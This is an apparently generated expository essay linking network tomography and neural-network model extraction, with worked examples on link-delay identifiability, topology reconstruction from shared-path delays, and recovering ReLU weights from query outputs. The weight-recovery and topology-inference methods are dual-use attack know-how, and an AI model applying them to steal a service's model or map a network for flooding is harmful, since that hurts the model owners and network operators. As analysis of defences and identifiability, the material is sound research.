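# Perturbing a model's outputs to prevent extraction: what network tomography shows about hiding structure

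## Inferring hidden structure from outputs alone

An internet provider carries packets of data without publishing a map of its routers and cables. A company that sells access to a machine-learning model returns the model's answers without releasing the model itself. In either case, someone outside can send inputs, read the outputs and try to infer what produced them. Two research fields study how much can be inferred this way. Network tomography infers a network's internal links or layout from measurements between points at its edge. Model extraction recovers a machine-learning model, or a working imitation of it, from its answers to queries.

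In both network tomography and model extraction, an outsider sees only inputs and outputs and wants to learn the hidden structure behind them, such as a network's layout and link delays, or a model's architecture, dimensions and weights (the numbers set by training). The owner can respond by perturbing the outputs, which means deliberately changing them before release. But an authorised user, someone the owner wants to serve, must still get a stated quantity to a stated accuracy. *SecureNT* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for networks and criticises earlier protections because they typically left the measurements useless even to users the operator trusted.

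### Network tomography

The statistician Yehuda Vardi coined the name "network tomography" in 1996. Castro, Coates and colleagues (2004) recount in *Network Tomography* that the problem resembled medical tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from readings taken outside it.

A link is a direct connection between two neighbouring machines, and a path is the chain of links that a packet follows from sender to receiver. Delays add up, so the delay on a path is the sum of the delays on its links. Write x for the list of link delays and y for the list of measured path delays. The routing matrix R is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each path and a column for each link, and a 1 wherever that path uses that link. Leaving out measurement noise, the whole model is

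y = Rx

A sender is joined to a router by link 1, and the router is joined to a receiver by link 2. If a packet takes 10 ms from end to end, the link delays x₁ and x₂ satisfy one equation, x₁ + x₂ = 10. The delays could be 4 and 6, 9 and 1, or any other pair with that sum, and repeating the measurement would not narrow the choice. If the operator can also time packets as far as the router, and gets 4 ms, then R has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the only solution is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 6. The link delays are now identifiable, meaning that the observations fix them uniquely. Ma, He and colleagues point out in *Identifiability of Link Metrics Based on End-to-end Path Measurements* that if two links always appear together on the measured paths, the measurements can reveal only the sum of their metrics.

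The model covers packet loss as well as delay. If 90% of packets survive one link and 80% survive the next, 72% arrive, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Capacity fits the model less well, because a path's capacity is that of its narrowest link.

Operators own routers but still need these methods, because a packet's route often crosses networks with several owners. Castro and colleagues note that those owners have little incentive to collect and share figures on delay and loss, and generally treat them as confidential. Even inside one network, measuring every link directly adds traffic, and many internal devices don't support it. The standard diagnostic tool, traceroute, depends on each router along a path sending back a reply, so it works only where routers respond. Timing packets from edge to edge avoids these problems. Researchers still build on the method. *Adaptive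 E2E Monitoring Path Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the background for locating failures in optical networks that span several domains.

An operator doing this normally knows R and solves for x, while an outsider starts with neither and usually wants R. *PLATONT* (2025) lists estimating link delays and reconstructing a network's layout as separate tasks within the field. The distinction matters for any defence because the operator may want authorised users to be able to estimate delays without letting outsiders reconstruct the layout.

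### A source and three receivers

Total path delays say very little about layout on their own. A reading of 10 ms to one receiver and 12 ms to another fits two routes with nothing in common just as well as two routes that split at the last router. The outsider needs to know how much delay the two routes have in common. Hou, Wang and colleagues, in *Combating Adversarial Network Topology Inference by Proactive Topology Obfuscation*, write this shared-path delay as x with two subscripts: x₁₂ is the total delay on the links that lie on both the route to receiver 1 and the route to receiver 2. (It is something the outsider measures, and not an entry in the list x of link delays.)

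Put one source and three receivers at the edge of a hidden network, and suppose the outsider finds x₁₂ = 5 ms, x₁₃ = 2 ms and x₂₃ = 2 ms. Receivers 1 and 2 have the most delay in common, so their routes stay together longest. The route to receiver 3 leaves after 2 ms. The other two routes continue together for another 5 − 2 = 3 ms before they part. The hidden tree therefore looks like this:

```
source ──2 ms── A ──3 ms── B ──── receiver 1
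                │          │
                │          └───── receiver 2
                │
                └──────────────── receiver 3
```

The two smaller readings must be equal. The route to receiver 3 branches off at A, before the routes to receivers 1 and 2 separate, so it shares the same 2 ms with each of them. Readings of 5, 2 and 3 would fit no tree, and an outsider who got them would suspect noise or tampering.

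If a is the delay from the source to A and b is the delay from A to B, the readings written in the form y = Rx are a + b = 5 and a = 2. This is the two-link system again, but here the outsider also had to work out which links belong in which equation.

The tree omits routers where no routes split, because the outsider can't detect them from the readings. The 3 ms "link" between A and B may therefore be a chain of several links. Hou and colleagues call this simplified map a logical tree. To find the delay on the last stretch to each receiver, which no other route shares, the outsider needs the total delays as well as the shared-path delays.

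*Maximum Likelihood Network Topology Identification from Edge-based Unicast Measurements*, by Coates, Castro and Nowak, describes a way to measure shared delay from the edge of a network without synchronised clocks or help from the routers. The source sends two small packets to receiver 1, with a large packet between them addressed to receiver 2. On the links that the two routes share, the second small packet queues behind the large one and falls further behind the first. After the routes part, the gap stays roughly constant, so receiver 1 only needs to measure the time between the two arrivals. In the paper's internet experiments, the large packet was 1,500 bytes and the small ones were 56 bytes each. The widening of the gap is a different quantity from ordinary travel time over the shared links, but it also accumulates link by link, which is enough to rebuild the tree. Other traffic disturbs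 single readings, so the method averages over many.

### Why attackers want the layout

A link-flooding attack congests a few links inside a network to cut off servers beyond them. The attacker controls a botnet, a large set of hijacked computers, and has each one send modest, ordinary-looking traffic to destinations chosen so that all the flows cross the same links. In *The Crossfire Attack*, Kang, Lee and Gligor estimated from internet measurements that flooding fifteen well-chosen links could block 33% of connections to the West Coast of the United States, and up to 53% for some individual states. The servers under attack never receive the hostile traffic, so the attack is very hard for them to detect.

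The attacker has to know which routes cross which links. *NetHide* (Meier, Tsankov and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which an attacker without the layout needed five times as many flows to congest an arbitrary link, and congesting a particular link was orders of magnitude harder. It cites the Spamhaus attack, which flooded links at internet exchange points in Europe and Asia, as a real case.

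In both papers the attacker maps the network with traceroute, so their figures are evidence that a map is valuable, not that attackers have used tomography to get one. Administrators can turn off traceroute replies, but Hou and colleagues argue that edge-to-edge timing would remain a threat. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RoTO* that this timing method needs only basic connectivity, with no access to traffic logs or routing protocols. Even the small tree above contains information a flooder wants, because it shows that traffic to receivers 1 and 2 crosses the link from A to B and traffic to receiver 3 does not.

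### Model extraction

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A customer sends it an input, or query, such as a photograph, and the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The service may release the logits, the probabilities, or only the winning label, "cat".

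Each step loses information. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would have given the same probabilities, and the label stays the same as long as "cat" scores highest.

The simplest extraction needs only school algebra. Suppose a model takes two numbers, u and v, and computes the logit w₁u + w₂v + β, with w₁, w₂ and β secret. An outsider who queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reads logits of −1, 1 and 2 can work out that β = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. If the service instead returns the probability p of a yes-or-no answer, the outsider can compute the logit as log(p/(1 − p)) and solve as before. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) credits Tramèr and colleagues with the general result that, for a linear model with d inputs, d + 1 random queries reveal all d + 1 parameters with high probability.

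This is again y = Rx, but the outsider is in a much better position. Someone querying a model sets the rows of R by choosing the queries, whereas in a network the owner's routing fixes the rows. An outsider probing the network can choose the endpoints but may not know the rows.

Recovering w₁, w₂ and β is structural extraction, which aims at a model's weights, dimensions or architecture. Functional extraction is the training of a substitute that behaves like the model, whatever its inner structure. The usual method is distillation, in which the outsider collects many inputs, records the target's answers and trains a new model on the pairs. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) opens with a question about both aims. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) built one attack that trained a substitute on the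 target's answers and another that computed the weights of a two-layer neural network directly from its outputs.

Even a flawless structural attack cannot determine the exact original network from its outputs. A neural network is made of layers of small units called neurons, and renumbering the neurons in a layer doesn't change any output. In the common ReLU type of network, doubling everything that feeds into a neuron and halving the weights on its output doesn't change any output either. These changes are called symmetries, and a neural network can be identifiable only up to symmetries.

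Functional extraction, for its part, doesn't bring the structure along with the behaviour. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, describe a test of the best case a copyist could hope for, in which the copyist knows the owner's architecture, training method and exact training data. The researchers simply ran the owner's training procedure twice. The two models came out different, owing to random starting weights, the random order of the data and even slight nondeterminism in the graphics chips. (The paper's own term for a copy that agrees with the original on every input is "functionally equivalent extraction". Since the attack that achieves it works by recovering weights, it belongs with structural extraction in spite of the name.)

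Whether such differences matter to an outsider depends on the motive. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish thieves, who want to stop paying for the service, from attackers on reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that is good at the task and would prefer that it avoid the original's mistakes. An attacker on reconnaissance wants the copy to reproduce those mistakes, in order to search it at leisure for inputs that fool the original or for signs of whose data the original was trained on. A thief threatens the owner's investment in data, design and computing, while an attacker on reconnaissance threatens the security of a running service. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes perturbation among the owner's defences and identifies the trade-off between protection and usefulness as a critical difficulty, much as the designers of SecureNT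 did for networks.

### Two literatures and two questions

A few searches found no paper that connects network tomography to model extraction, though one may exist. *Neural Network Tomography* (2020) uses neural networks to carry out ordinary network tomography. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) applies identifiability theory to the final layer of a language model, but takes that theory from earlier work on neural networks. The closest research concerns systems in which several language models pass messages to one another. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) and *Illusion* (2026) both describe methods meant to hide which model sends messages to which. In *Illusion*, however, the attacker has already obtained the messages, and so sees much more than what is visible at the network's edge. The comparison between tomography and extraction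 is therefore original reasoning from two literatures, not an established result in either.

Whether a perturbation hides structure depends on the answers to two questions. The first is when a perturbation leaves many hidden structures possible. Changing the outputs doesn't guarantee this. If the owner of the three-receiver network adds 1 ms to every shared-path delay, the outsider measures shared-path delays of 6, 3 and 3 ms, draws the same tree with the same 3 ms internal link, and gets only the first stretch's delay wrong. The answer depends on the consistent set, which is all the hidden structures that could have produced what the outsider saw, given what the outsider knows about the perturbation. The outsider may know a lot about it. Meier and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secret inputs and random choices.

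The other question is how useful the perturbed outputs remain to the authorised user. A user who needs only the total delay to receiver 1 can tolerate a lot of confusion about where the routes fork, but one who needs the delay between A and B needs the same number that the outsider gets by subtracting 2 from 5. A model's paying customer may send the same queries as a thief and needs correct answers.

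## When end-to-end measurements determine a network

Estimating link delays and reconstructing a network's layout both start from y = Rx, but they can be solved under different conditions. Estimating delays on a known layout depends on how many independent paths someone can measure, while reconstructing the layout depends on whether the routers branch and whether each link contributes to the measurements.

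### Link delays on a known layout

When R is known, y = Rx is a set of simultaneous equations. All the link delays are identifiable if and only if R has as many independent rows as there are links (that is, its rank equals the number of links). A row is independent if no combination of the other rows adds up to it. A path whose row is not independent adds no information, however often the operator times it.

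The rank condition is exact, but it doesn't help an engineer much in deciding where to put equipment. Ma and colleagues translated it into conditions on the network's layout. They call a machine that can send and receive measurement packets a monitor. They assume that monitors can steer a packet along any route that starts and ends at different monitors and visits no node twice, and that each link has the same delay in both directions. The operator of a single network can often meet these generous assumptions, but an outsider has to accept whatever routes the network provides. So if path totals can't determine a link's delay under these assumptions, they can't determine it for the outsider either.

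Take two monitors, m₁ and m₂, and two routers, a and b, with the true delays in milliseconds marked on the links:

```
          3           4
     ┌─────────  a ─────────┐
     │           │          │
    m₁           │ 5        m₂
     │           │          │
     └─────────  b ─────────┘
          2           6
```

Only four routes between the monitors avoid visiting a node twice:

| Route | Sum of links | Total (ms) |
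|---|---|---|
| m₁ – a – m₂ | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| m₁ – b – m₂ | 2 + 6 | 8 |
| m₁ – a – b – m₂ | 3 + 5 + 6 | 14 |
| m₁ – b – a – m₂ | 2 + 5 + 4 | 11 |

Four equations can't uniquely determine five unknowns. Suppose both links at m₁ were 1 ms slower and both links at m₂ were 1 ms faster. Every route uses exactly one link at each monitor, so the totals would still be 7, 8, 14 and 11.

### Why the links beside the monitors stay ambiguous

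Ma and colleagues prove that two monitors can never identify every link in a network of two or more links, wherever the monitors stand. The proof grants the operator a good deal. Assume that someone has already supplied the delay on every interior link, meaning every link that touches neither monitor. Subtracting those delays from each measured total leaves

W(m₁, aᵢ) + W(bⱼ, m₂) = φᵢⱼ

Here W is the delay on a link, aᵢ is one of the k₁ neighbours of the first monitor, bⱼ is one of the k₂ neighbours of the second, and φᵢⱼ is what remains of the total. There are k₁ + k₂ unknowns and up to k₁ × k₂ equations, which seems like enough to solve for the unknowns.

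In the small network both counts are four. The two direct routes give 7 and 8 ms, and subtracting 5 ms for the link between a and b from the two longer routes gives 9 and 6 ms. Since 7 + 8 and 9 + 6 both add up the same four links, they must be equal, so any three of the equations imply the fourth. In general only k₁ + k₂ − 1 of the equations are independent, which is one too few to solve for every link.

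That one missing equation makes the delay of every link beside a monitor ambiguous, because subtracting any amount from each delay at one monitor and adding it to each delay at the other leaves the end-to-end measurements unchanged. The only exception is a direct link between the monitors, which they can time by itself. Knowing any one of the ambiguous delays would determine the rest. Letting packets loop inside the network doesn't help, since a loop through interior links adds no information about the outer ones.

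The link between a and b is in a better position. Add the two routes that cross it, subtract the two that don't, and the outer links cancel:

W(a, b) = ½ (14 + 11 − 7 − 8) = 5

The factor of one half is needed because the two crossing routes together count the link twice. Ma and colleagues call a link that can be isolated this way a cross-link. A second kind of link, a shortcut, joins the two ends of a path whose delay is already known. Replacing that path with the shortcut in a longer route changes the total delay by the difference between their two delays, which gives the shortcut's delay.

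When every interior link is of one kind or the other, two monitors identify the whole interior. For an interior in one piece, with no direct link between the monitors, this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

1. After the deletion of any one interior link, the network is still 2-edge-connected, which means that losing any one further link would not split it.
2. After the addition of an imaginary direct link between the monitors, the network is 3-vertex-connected, which means that losing any two nodes would not split it.

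The small network passes. Without the link between a and b, it is a ring, which stays connected if any one link is removed. When an imaginary link from m₁ to m₂ is added to the full network, every node is linked directly to every other.

When either condition fails, familiar ambiguities return. If two interior links are the only connections to a region with no monitor, every route that enters by one must leave by the other, so the operator learns only the sum of their metrics. *Identification of Additive Link Metrics* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2020) shows that if two nodes are the only way into such a region, they act as its monitors. The measurements then give one equation too few to determine the links just inside the region, as they do for the links beside the real monitors.

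With three or more monitors, complete identification becomes possible. The extended graph adds two imaginary monitors, each connected to every real monitor. All the real links are then interior links of a two-monitor network, so the earlier theorem applies, and its two conditions merge into one. Ma and colleagues prove that the real monitors identify every link exactly when the extended graph is 3-vertex-connected. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the network. In the small example, turning router a into a monitor is enough, because the direct reading of 3 ms from m₁ to a removes the ambiguity and determines every other delay.

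### How many monitors real networks need

Complete identification can require many monitors. Ma and colleagues devised an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient set of monitors and ran it on maps of real networks. Among nine internet providers in the Rocketfuel collection, the share of nodes that had to be monitors ranged from 15% at Level3 to 64% at Abovenet. Five maps from CAIDA, an internet-measurement organisation, gave a wider range, from 11% to 84%. Ma's *Identifiability of link metrics in communication networks* gives 60% of all nodes as an example of a large requirement, but some of these networks needed more.

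Many of the monitors needed are poorly connected routers. A router with only one link must be a monitor because a packet cannot enter and leave it without repeating a node. A router with exactly two links must also be a monitor, since any route through it uses both links and measurements give only their sum. Providers' maps contain many one-link routers, mostly gateways to customers or other providers.

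The placement of monitors matters even when almost every node has one. When the researchers put monitors on a random 99% of the nodes in the Rocketfuel networks, at most half of the placements identified every link. Missing one gateway is enough to make a placement fail. All these figures depend on delays being equal in both directions. If they differ, every connected node must be a monitor, according to a proof by Xia and Tse that Ma and colleagues cite.

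### Rebuilding an unknown layout

An outsider without the map infers the network's structure from the delay on the path that each pair of receivers shares. Coates and colleagues estimate this delay with three-packet probes, by measuring how much the gap between two small packets widens. The sender tests each pair in two configurations, with a different receiver getting the small packets in each, so ten receivers need 90 kinds of measurement.

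Packet loss can also reveal a network's structure. Duffield, Horowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Multicast Topology Inference From Measured End-to-End Loss*, use multicast, in which the source sends one packet and routers copy it wherever the routes divide. On the links that two receivers share, there is only one packet for both, so if it is lost there, neither receives it. Suppose that 90% of packets survive the shared links, and that 80% of those then survive the separate links to receiver 1 and 50% survive those to receiver 2. Receiver 1 gets 72% of the packets, receiver 2 gets 45%, and both get 36%. The outsider sees only those three figures but can calculate the survival rate on the shared links as 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.36 = 0.9.

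A third way works if the receivers can also time packets to one another and the packets follow the same tree. Suppose the source of the three-receiver network in the previous section is 9 ms from receiver 1 and 8 ms from receiver 2, and the two receivers are 7 ms apart. Then 9 + 8 counts the shared links twice and the separate stretches once. Subtracting the 7 ms for the separate stretches and halving the result gives x₁₂ = 5 ms, by the same arithmetic as for a cross-link.

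Repeatedly grouping receivers rebuilds the tree. The pair with the largest shared-path delay must have the same parent, meaning that the same router comes last on both routes. If either receiver shared a longer path with another receiver, that pair would have a larger shared-path delay. Duffield and colleagues make this argument for shared loss, and it also applies to delay.

Ni and Tatikonda (2018), in *Network Tomography Based on Additive Metrics*, develop this into rooted neighbour-joining, a version of an algorithm that biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees from living species. (The biologists have the harder job, because their common ancestor is lost, whereas the source of a probe is a machine that the investigator controls.) With the readings x₁₂ = 5, x₁₃ = 2 and x₂₃ = 2, it goes as follows:

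1. The largest reading is 5, so receivers 1 and 2 get a common parent, B, which is 5 ms from the source.
2. Receiver 3 shares only 2 ms with either of them, so it does not belong under B.
3. B replaces receivers 1 and 2 in the list. Its shared-path delay with receiver 3 is 2 ms, the value that both receivers had.
4. B and receiver 3 are the only pair left. They get a common parent, A, which is 2 ms from the source, and this completes the tree drawn earlier.

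If all three readings had been 5, receiver 3 would have joined the other two at step 2, and the tree would have had a single three-way fork.

Grouping joins one pair at a time and doesn't revisit earlier choices, so a misleading reading early on can make everything above it wrong. Coates and colleagues compare whole trees instead. For each tree, they find the non-negative link delays that best fit the readings, then score the tree by its likelihood, the probability of the actual readings if that tree were the true one. Three receivers allow four trees. Three of these pair two of the receivers, and the fourth has a single fork. The tree that pairs receivers 1 and 2 reproduces 5, 2 and 2 exactly. If the readings are equally reliable, the best fit for the tree that pairs receivers 1 and 3 is 3 ms for all three, because a closer fit would require a negative delay.

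A tree with more links can always fit at least as well, so each link costs a fixed penalty. The quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood − λ × (number of links)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Ten receivers allow about 280 million trees, too many to try one by one. The program therefore wanders from tree to tree, inserting a fork above two branches or removing one, and spends most of its time among trees that fit well. The extra work pays off when some readings are less reliable than others. In a simulation of that kind, the likelihood method found the true tree in 912 of 1,000 runs, and a pair-grouping method found it in 734.

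### Routers and links that leave no trace

Even perfect measurements give only the logical tree, which omits routers where no routes split. An operator who knows that such a router exists can put a monitor on it, but an outsider can't.

Links with zero delay are also invisible. If the link from A to B took no time, the three shared-path delays would all be 2 ms, as if the routes had split three ways at A. The equivalent for loss is a link that never drops a packet. Duffield and colleagues remove such links, merge their endpoints, and prove that the remaining tree is identifiable.

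Whether a link counts as zero depends on the measurement. Coates and colleagues needed the second small packet to queue behind the large one. With their packet sizes, the gap between the two small packets doesn't grow at a link more than 25 times faster than the one before it, because the large packet has left before the second small one arrives. Such a link may be thousands of kilometres long and take a long time to cross, but still add nothing to the measured gap.

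In their internet experiment, the researchers sent probes from Rice University in Texas to ten receivers and detected a switch inside the university's own network, of a type that traceroute doesn't report. But the reconstructed tree left out a backbone connection between Texas and Indianapolis. The researchers suspected that the connection was too fast to cause measurable queueing, though they could not rule out that the network was spreading traffic over several routes. No probes were lost in five of the six runs, so a method based on loss could not have reconstructed the tree from those runs.

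Ni and Tatikonda point out that quantities that add up along a path can be combined into another quantity that does too. An outsider who measures both delay and loss could therefore detect a link that contributes to only one of them. These measurements would not reveal the routers' addresses, so an outsider who learns that some link carries the traffic for receivers 1 and 2 would have to find out by other means which machines it connects.

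### Testing the injectivity theorem in RoTO

Du and colleagues base their defence on a theorem about shared-path delays. They write the topology as a matrix of zeros and ones, A, with a row for each pair of receivers and a column for each internal link, and the link delays as a vector, μ. The shared-path delays are then Aμ. According to the theorem, the map from A to Aμ is injective for a known μ, so two different topologies never give the same shared-path delays.

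This is false as stated, as the three-receiver network shows. Suppose the outsider knows that there are two internal links, with delays of 2 ms and 0 ms, and that every shared-path delay is 2 ms. The 2 ms link must come first, but the 0 ms link could lead to receivers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, so three different tables give the same Aμ.

The gap in the proof is in a step that moves part of the tree from one parent to another at the same distance from the source. Du and colleagues conclude that this must change some shared-path delay. That is true when every internal link has a positive delay, but moving a receiver across a zero-delay link changes none of the shared-path delays.

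Positive delays are not quite enough by themselves. Suppose that the known delays are 1, 1 and 2 ms, and that the readings are x₁₂ = 4, x₁₃ = 2 and x₂₃ = 2. The first 2 ms could be the two short links in a row, followed by the long one, or the long link could come first. The router between the two short links sits in a different part of the network in each case. To exclude this, every internal router has to branch. Elsewhere in the paper Du and colleagues do treat internal nodes as branching points, and in their experiments link delays lie between 100 and 500 ms, so neither problem would have affected their results. (A harmless exception remains. If two links have equal delays, exchanging their column labels can change the table without changing the network.)

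Ni and Tatikonda credit Peter Buneman with proving a stronger theorem. If every link in a tree has positive length and every internal node has at least three links, the distances between the endpoints determine both the tree's shape and the length of every link. This matters because the theorem doesn't require knowing μ in advance, and a real outsider wouldn't know it.

It also limits how much injectivity helps a defender. Du and colleagues argue that their theorem justifies perturbing the readings, since any change may affect the reconstructed tree. But the theorem compares different trees with the same link delays. An outsider who doesn't know the delays can attribute a change in the readings to different delays on the same tree, as happened in the earlier example when the owner added 1 ms to every reading.

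### Where the observer stands

Whether a link is identifiable depends on both the network and the observer's position. In *Link Identifiability in Communication Networks with Two Monitors*, Ma, He and colleagues tried every pair of monitor positions in several of the Rocketfuel networks and recorded the best result. The table compares this result with the number of monitors needed to identify every link.

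| Network | Nodes | Monitors needed to identify every link | Links identifiable from the best two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abovenet | 182 | 117 | 126 of 294 (43%) |
| Telstra | 318 | 164 | 480 of 758 (63%) |
| Exodus | 201 | 85 | 295 of 434 (68%) |
| AT&T | 631 | 208 | 1,708 of 2,078 (82%) |
| Level3 | 624 | 94 | 5,146 of 5,298 (97%) |

At Level3, two well-placed monitors can identify almost all links, and most of the other 92 are used to identify the last 3%. The high percentages of identifiable links come from densely connected regions, which most providers' networks have. Placing monitors inside such a region is slightly worse than placing them outside, because the links that touch a monitor stay ambiguous. Two monitors outside the region, each with two separate routes into it, can identify every link inside, except in a special case where the region is a triangle.

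These percentages come from monitors that use a known map and controllable routes, so they don't carry over to an outsider who has neither. The position of the measurement points matters just as much when the layout is unknown. If the outsider in the three-receiver network loses access to receiver 2, the only shared-path delay left is x₁₃ = 2 ms. No measurable routes split at router B anymore, so B disappears from the tree and its 3 ms link merges into the final link to receiver 1. If the outsider loses receiver 3 instead, B stays and A disappears, so the 2 ms and 3 ms links merge into a single 5 ms link at the start of the tree.

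## When queries determine a neural network

The position of the endpoints limits what an outsider can learn about a computer network. Someone querying a model can often send any input, so most of the limits come from the model itself. Some changes to its weights alter no output, and some weights affect the output only for inputs that are hard to find.

### Two weights and their product

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output. The neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight w and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the result multiplied by the outgoing weight v:

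f(x) = v × ReLU(wx)

With w = 2 and v = 3, an input of 1 gives 6, an input of 10 gives 60, and any negative input gives 0. Weights of 4 and 1.5 would give the same outputs, and so would 1 and 6. Multiplying the incoming weight by a positive number c and dividing the outgoing weight by c leaves the product at 6, so an outsider who sees only the outputs can learn the product but not the individual weights.

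The number c must be positive. Weights of −2 and −3 also multiply to 6, but they make the neuron respond to negative inputs instead of positive ones, so f(1) would be 0 and f(−1) would be −6.

A neuron in a larger network has several incoming and outgoing weights, and a bias, which is a constant added before the ReLU. Rescaling the neuron multiplies all its incoming weights and its bias by c and divides all its outgoing weights by c. Every hidden neuron has its own c, and renumbering the neurons is still a symmetry.

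### The same equations as for links beside monitors

Take a hidden neuron with k₁ inputs and k₂ outputs, and suppose that none of its weights is zero. A path runs from one input through the neuron to one output, and its path product is wᵢvⱼ. Taking logarithms of the magnitudes turns the product into a sum:

log|wᵢ| + log|vⱼ| = log|wᵢvⱼ|

This has the same form as the equations that Ma and colleagues derived for the links beside two monitors, W(m₁, aᵢ) + W(bⱼ, m₂) = φᵢⱼ, with incoming weights in place of the first monitor's links and outgoing weights in place of the second's. Both systems have k₁ + k₂ unknowns but only k₁ + k₂ − 1 independent equations, which leaves the same ambiguity in each. Rescaling the neuron adds log c to every incoming term and subtracts it from every outgoing term, just as delay could be moved from one monitor's links to the other's.

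For example, incoming weights of 2 and 4 and outgoing weights of 3 and 5 have the path products 6, 10, 12 and 20. Both 6 × 20 and 10 × 12 equal the product of all four weights, so any three path products determine the fourth. Given the path products, knowing any one weight would determine the other three.

Logarithms of magnitudes leave out the signs. The signs of the path products determine the signs of the weights, except that the signs of all the neuron's weights could be flipped together. Flipping them changes the outputs, as the example with −2 and −3 showed, so the outsider needs one more bit of information about each neuron.

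Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, prove the general version for ReLU networks of any depth. They list the product along every path, with each bias starting a path of its own. If every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, this list and the signs of the weights determine the network up to rescaling. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the path products have exactly one degree of freedom fewer than the weights for each hidden neuron. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, a common size for reading handwritten digits, has 101,770 weights and biases, so 101,642 quantities are left to identify. (The step from path products to tomography's equations is original reasoning, like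 the rest of the comparison.)

### Where the match stops

A network operator can measure the total delay of a single path, but a query to a model returns a weighted sum of the path products for all the active paths, meaning those on which every hidden neuron is switched on. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues write this sum in a form much like y = Rx. Their R has a row for each query and a column for each path. If a path starts at an input, its entry is that input's value when the path is active and zero when it isn't.

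The hidden weights determine which paths are active, so someone querying a model can choose the input but doesn't know in advance which entries in the row will be zero.

A way around this is to look for the points where a neuron switches on or off. Add a second hidden neuron to the earlier example:

f(x) = 3 × ReLU(2x) + 4 × ReLU(x − 1)

The output rises by 6 for each unit of x between 0 and 1, and by 10 above 1. Subtracting 6 from 10 cancels the first neuron's contribution and leaves 4, the second neuron's path product. Adding and subtracting routes similarly isolated a cross-link. The weight-recovery attack by Jagielski and colleagues compares slopes this way at a switching point of each hidden neuron. With several inputs, the slope changes in each direction give the ratios between the neuron's incoming weights, and the position of the switching point then gives the neuron's bias.

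The missing bit is which side of the switching point the neuron is active on, and the change in slope doesn't show it. If the second neuron were 4 × ReLU(1 − x), its slope would go from −4 to 0, and the total slope would still increase by 4 at x = 1.

### Which networks are identifiable

Sometimes even a complete record of the outputs is not enough to determine the network. Two neurons in a layer are twins if the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. Twins switch at the same inputs, so the change in the output's slope there shows only their combined effect. Links that always appear together on the measured paths cause the same problem in network tomography.

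A different failure occurs in this pair of networks, which Stock and Gribonval give as an example:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

Both sides are equal for every x, but no renumbering or rescaling turns one network into the other. This happens because the path products on the left, −1 and 1, add up to zero. Stock and Gribonval call a network with one hidden layer irreducible if no group of hidden neurons has path products that cancel in this way for every pair of input and output. They prove that a network with one hidden layer is identifiable from some bounded set of inputs, up to renumbering and rescaling, if and only if it is irreducible and has no twins.

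For deeper networks, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions that are sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose two networks have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each, and produce the same outputs throughout some region of inputs. They must then be the same network, up to renumbering and rescaling, if both meet four conditions at every hidden layer:

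1. No neuron's incoming weights are a combination of those of other neurons in the layer. This means that a layer can't have more neurons than the one before it.
2. Every neuron switches on or off somewhere inside the region.
3. Wherever a neuron switches, the change reaches the output.
4. The switching points of later layers don't line up into a complete flat boundary, which an outsider could mistake for the boundary of a neuron in this layer.

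The paper gives a simple example of what goes wrong without the second condition. Let f(x) = ReLU(x + a) − a, where a is positive, and suppose the outsider only sees inputs of 1 or more. The neuron is always on for these inputs, so the output is always x, and a could be any positive number.

### Testing a finite set of queries

The theorem for deep networks assumes that the outsider knows the output at every point of a region, which would take infinitely many queries. The 2022 paper by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues gives a rank test for a finite set of queries.

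In the last example, holding the outgoing weight at 1 removes the freedom to rescale and leaves three unknowns: the incoming weight, the neuron's bias and the output's bias. Each query gives a matrix row showing how fast the output changes as each unknown changes. When the neuron is on, the row for input x is (x, 1, 1). Queries at 1 and 2 give (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), but more queries with the neuron on can't raise the rank to three because the last two columns are always equal. A query with the neuron off gives (0, 0, 1), which raises the rank to three, so these three queries are enough.

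In general, if the rank equals the number of unknowns, the only nearby networks that give the same answers are rescaled versions of the original. If the rank is lower, the test compares it with the rank of the larger matrix of active paths. If the two ranks are equal, the network is not identifiable from those queries; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. The larger matrix has a column for every path, and the researchers leave open how to compute its rank efficiently.

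The test uses the model's weights, so the owner could run it on a customer's queries, but an outsider could run it only after finding a candidate model. It rules out only alternatives with similar weights. Both networks in Stock and Gribonval's equation are locally identifiable, even though they produce the same outputs with very different weights.

For the rank to be high enough, the answers must contain at least as many numbers as there are unknowns. The network with 101,642 unknowns gives ten numbers per answer, so it would take at least 10,165 queries.

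### Weights recovered in practice

Attacks have needed many more queries than that. Jagielski and colleagues' method also worked only on networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, an outsider who finds a switching point can't easily tell which layer it belongs to, and small errors in reconstructing the first layer cause larger ones in the next.

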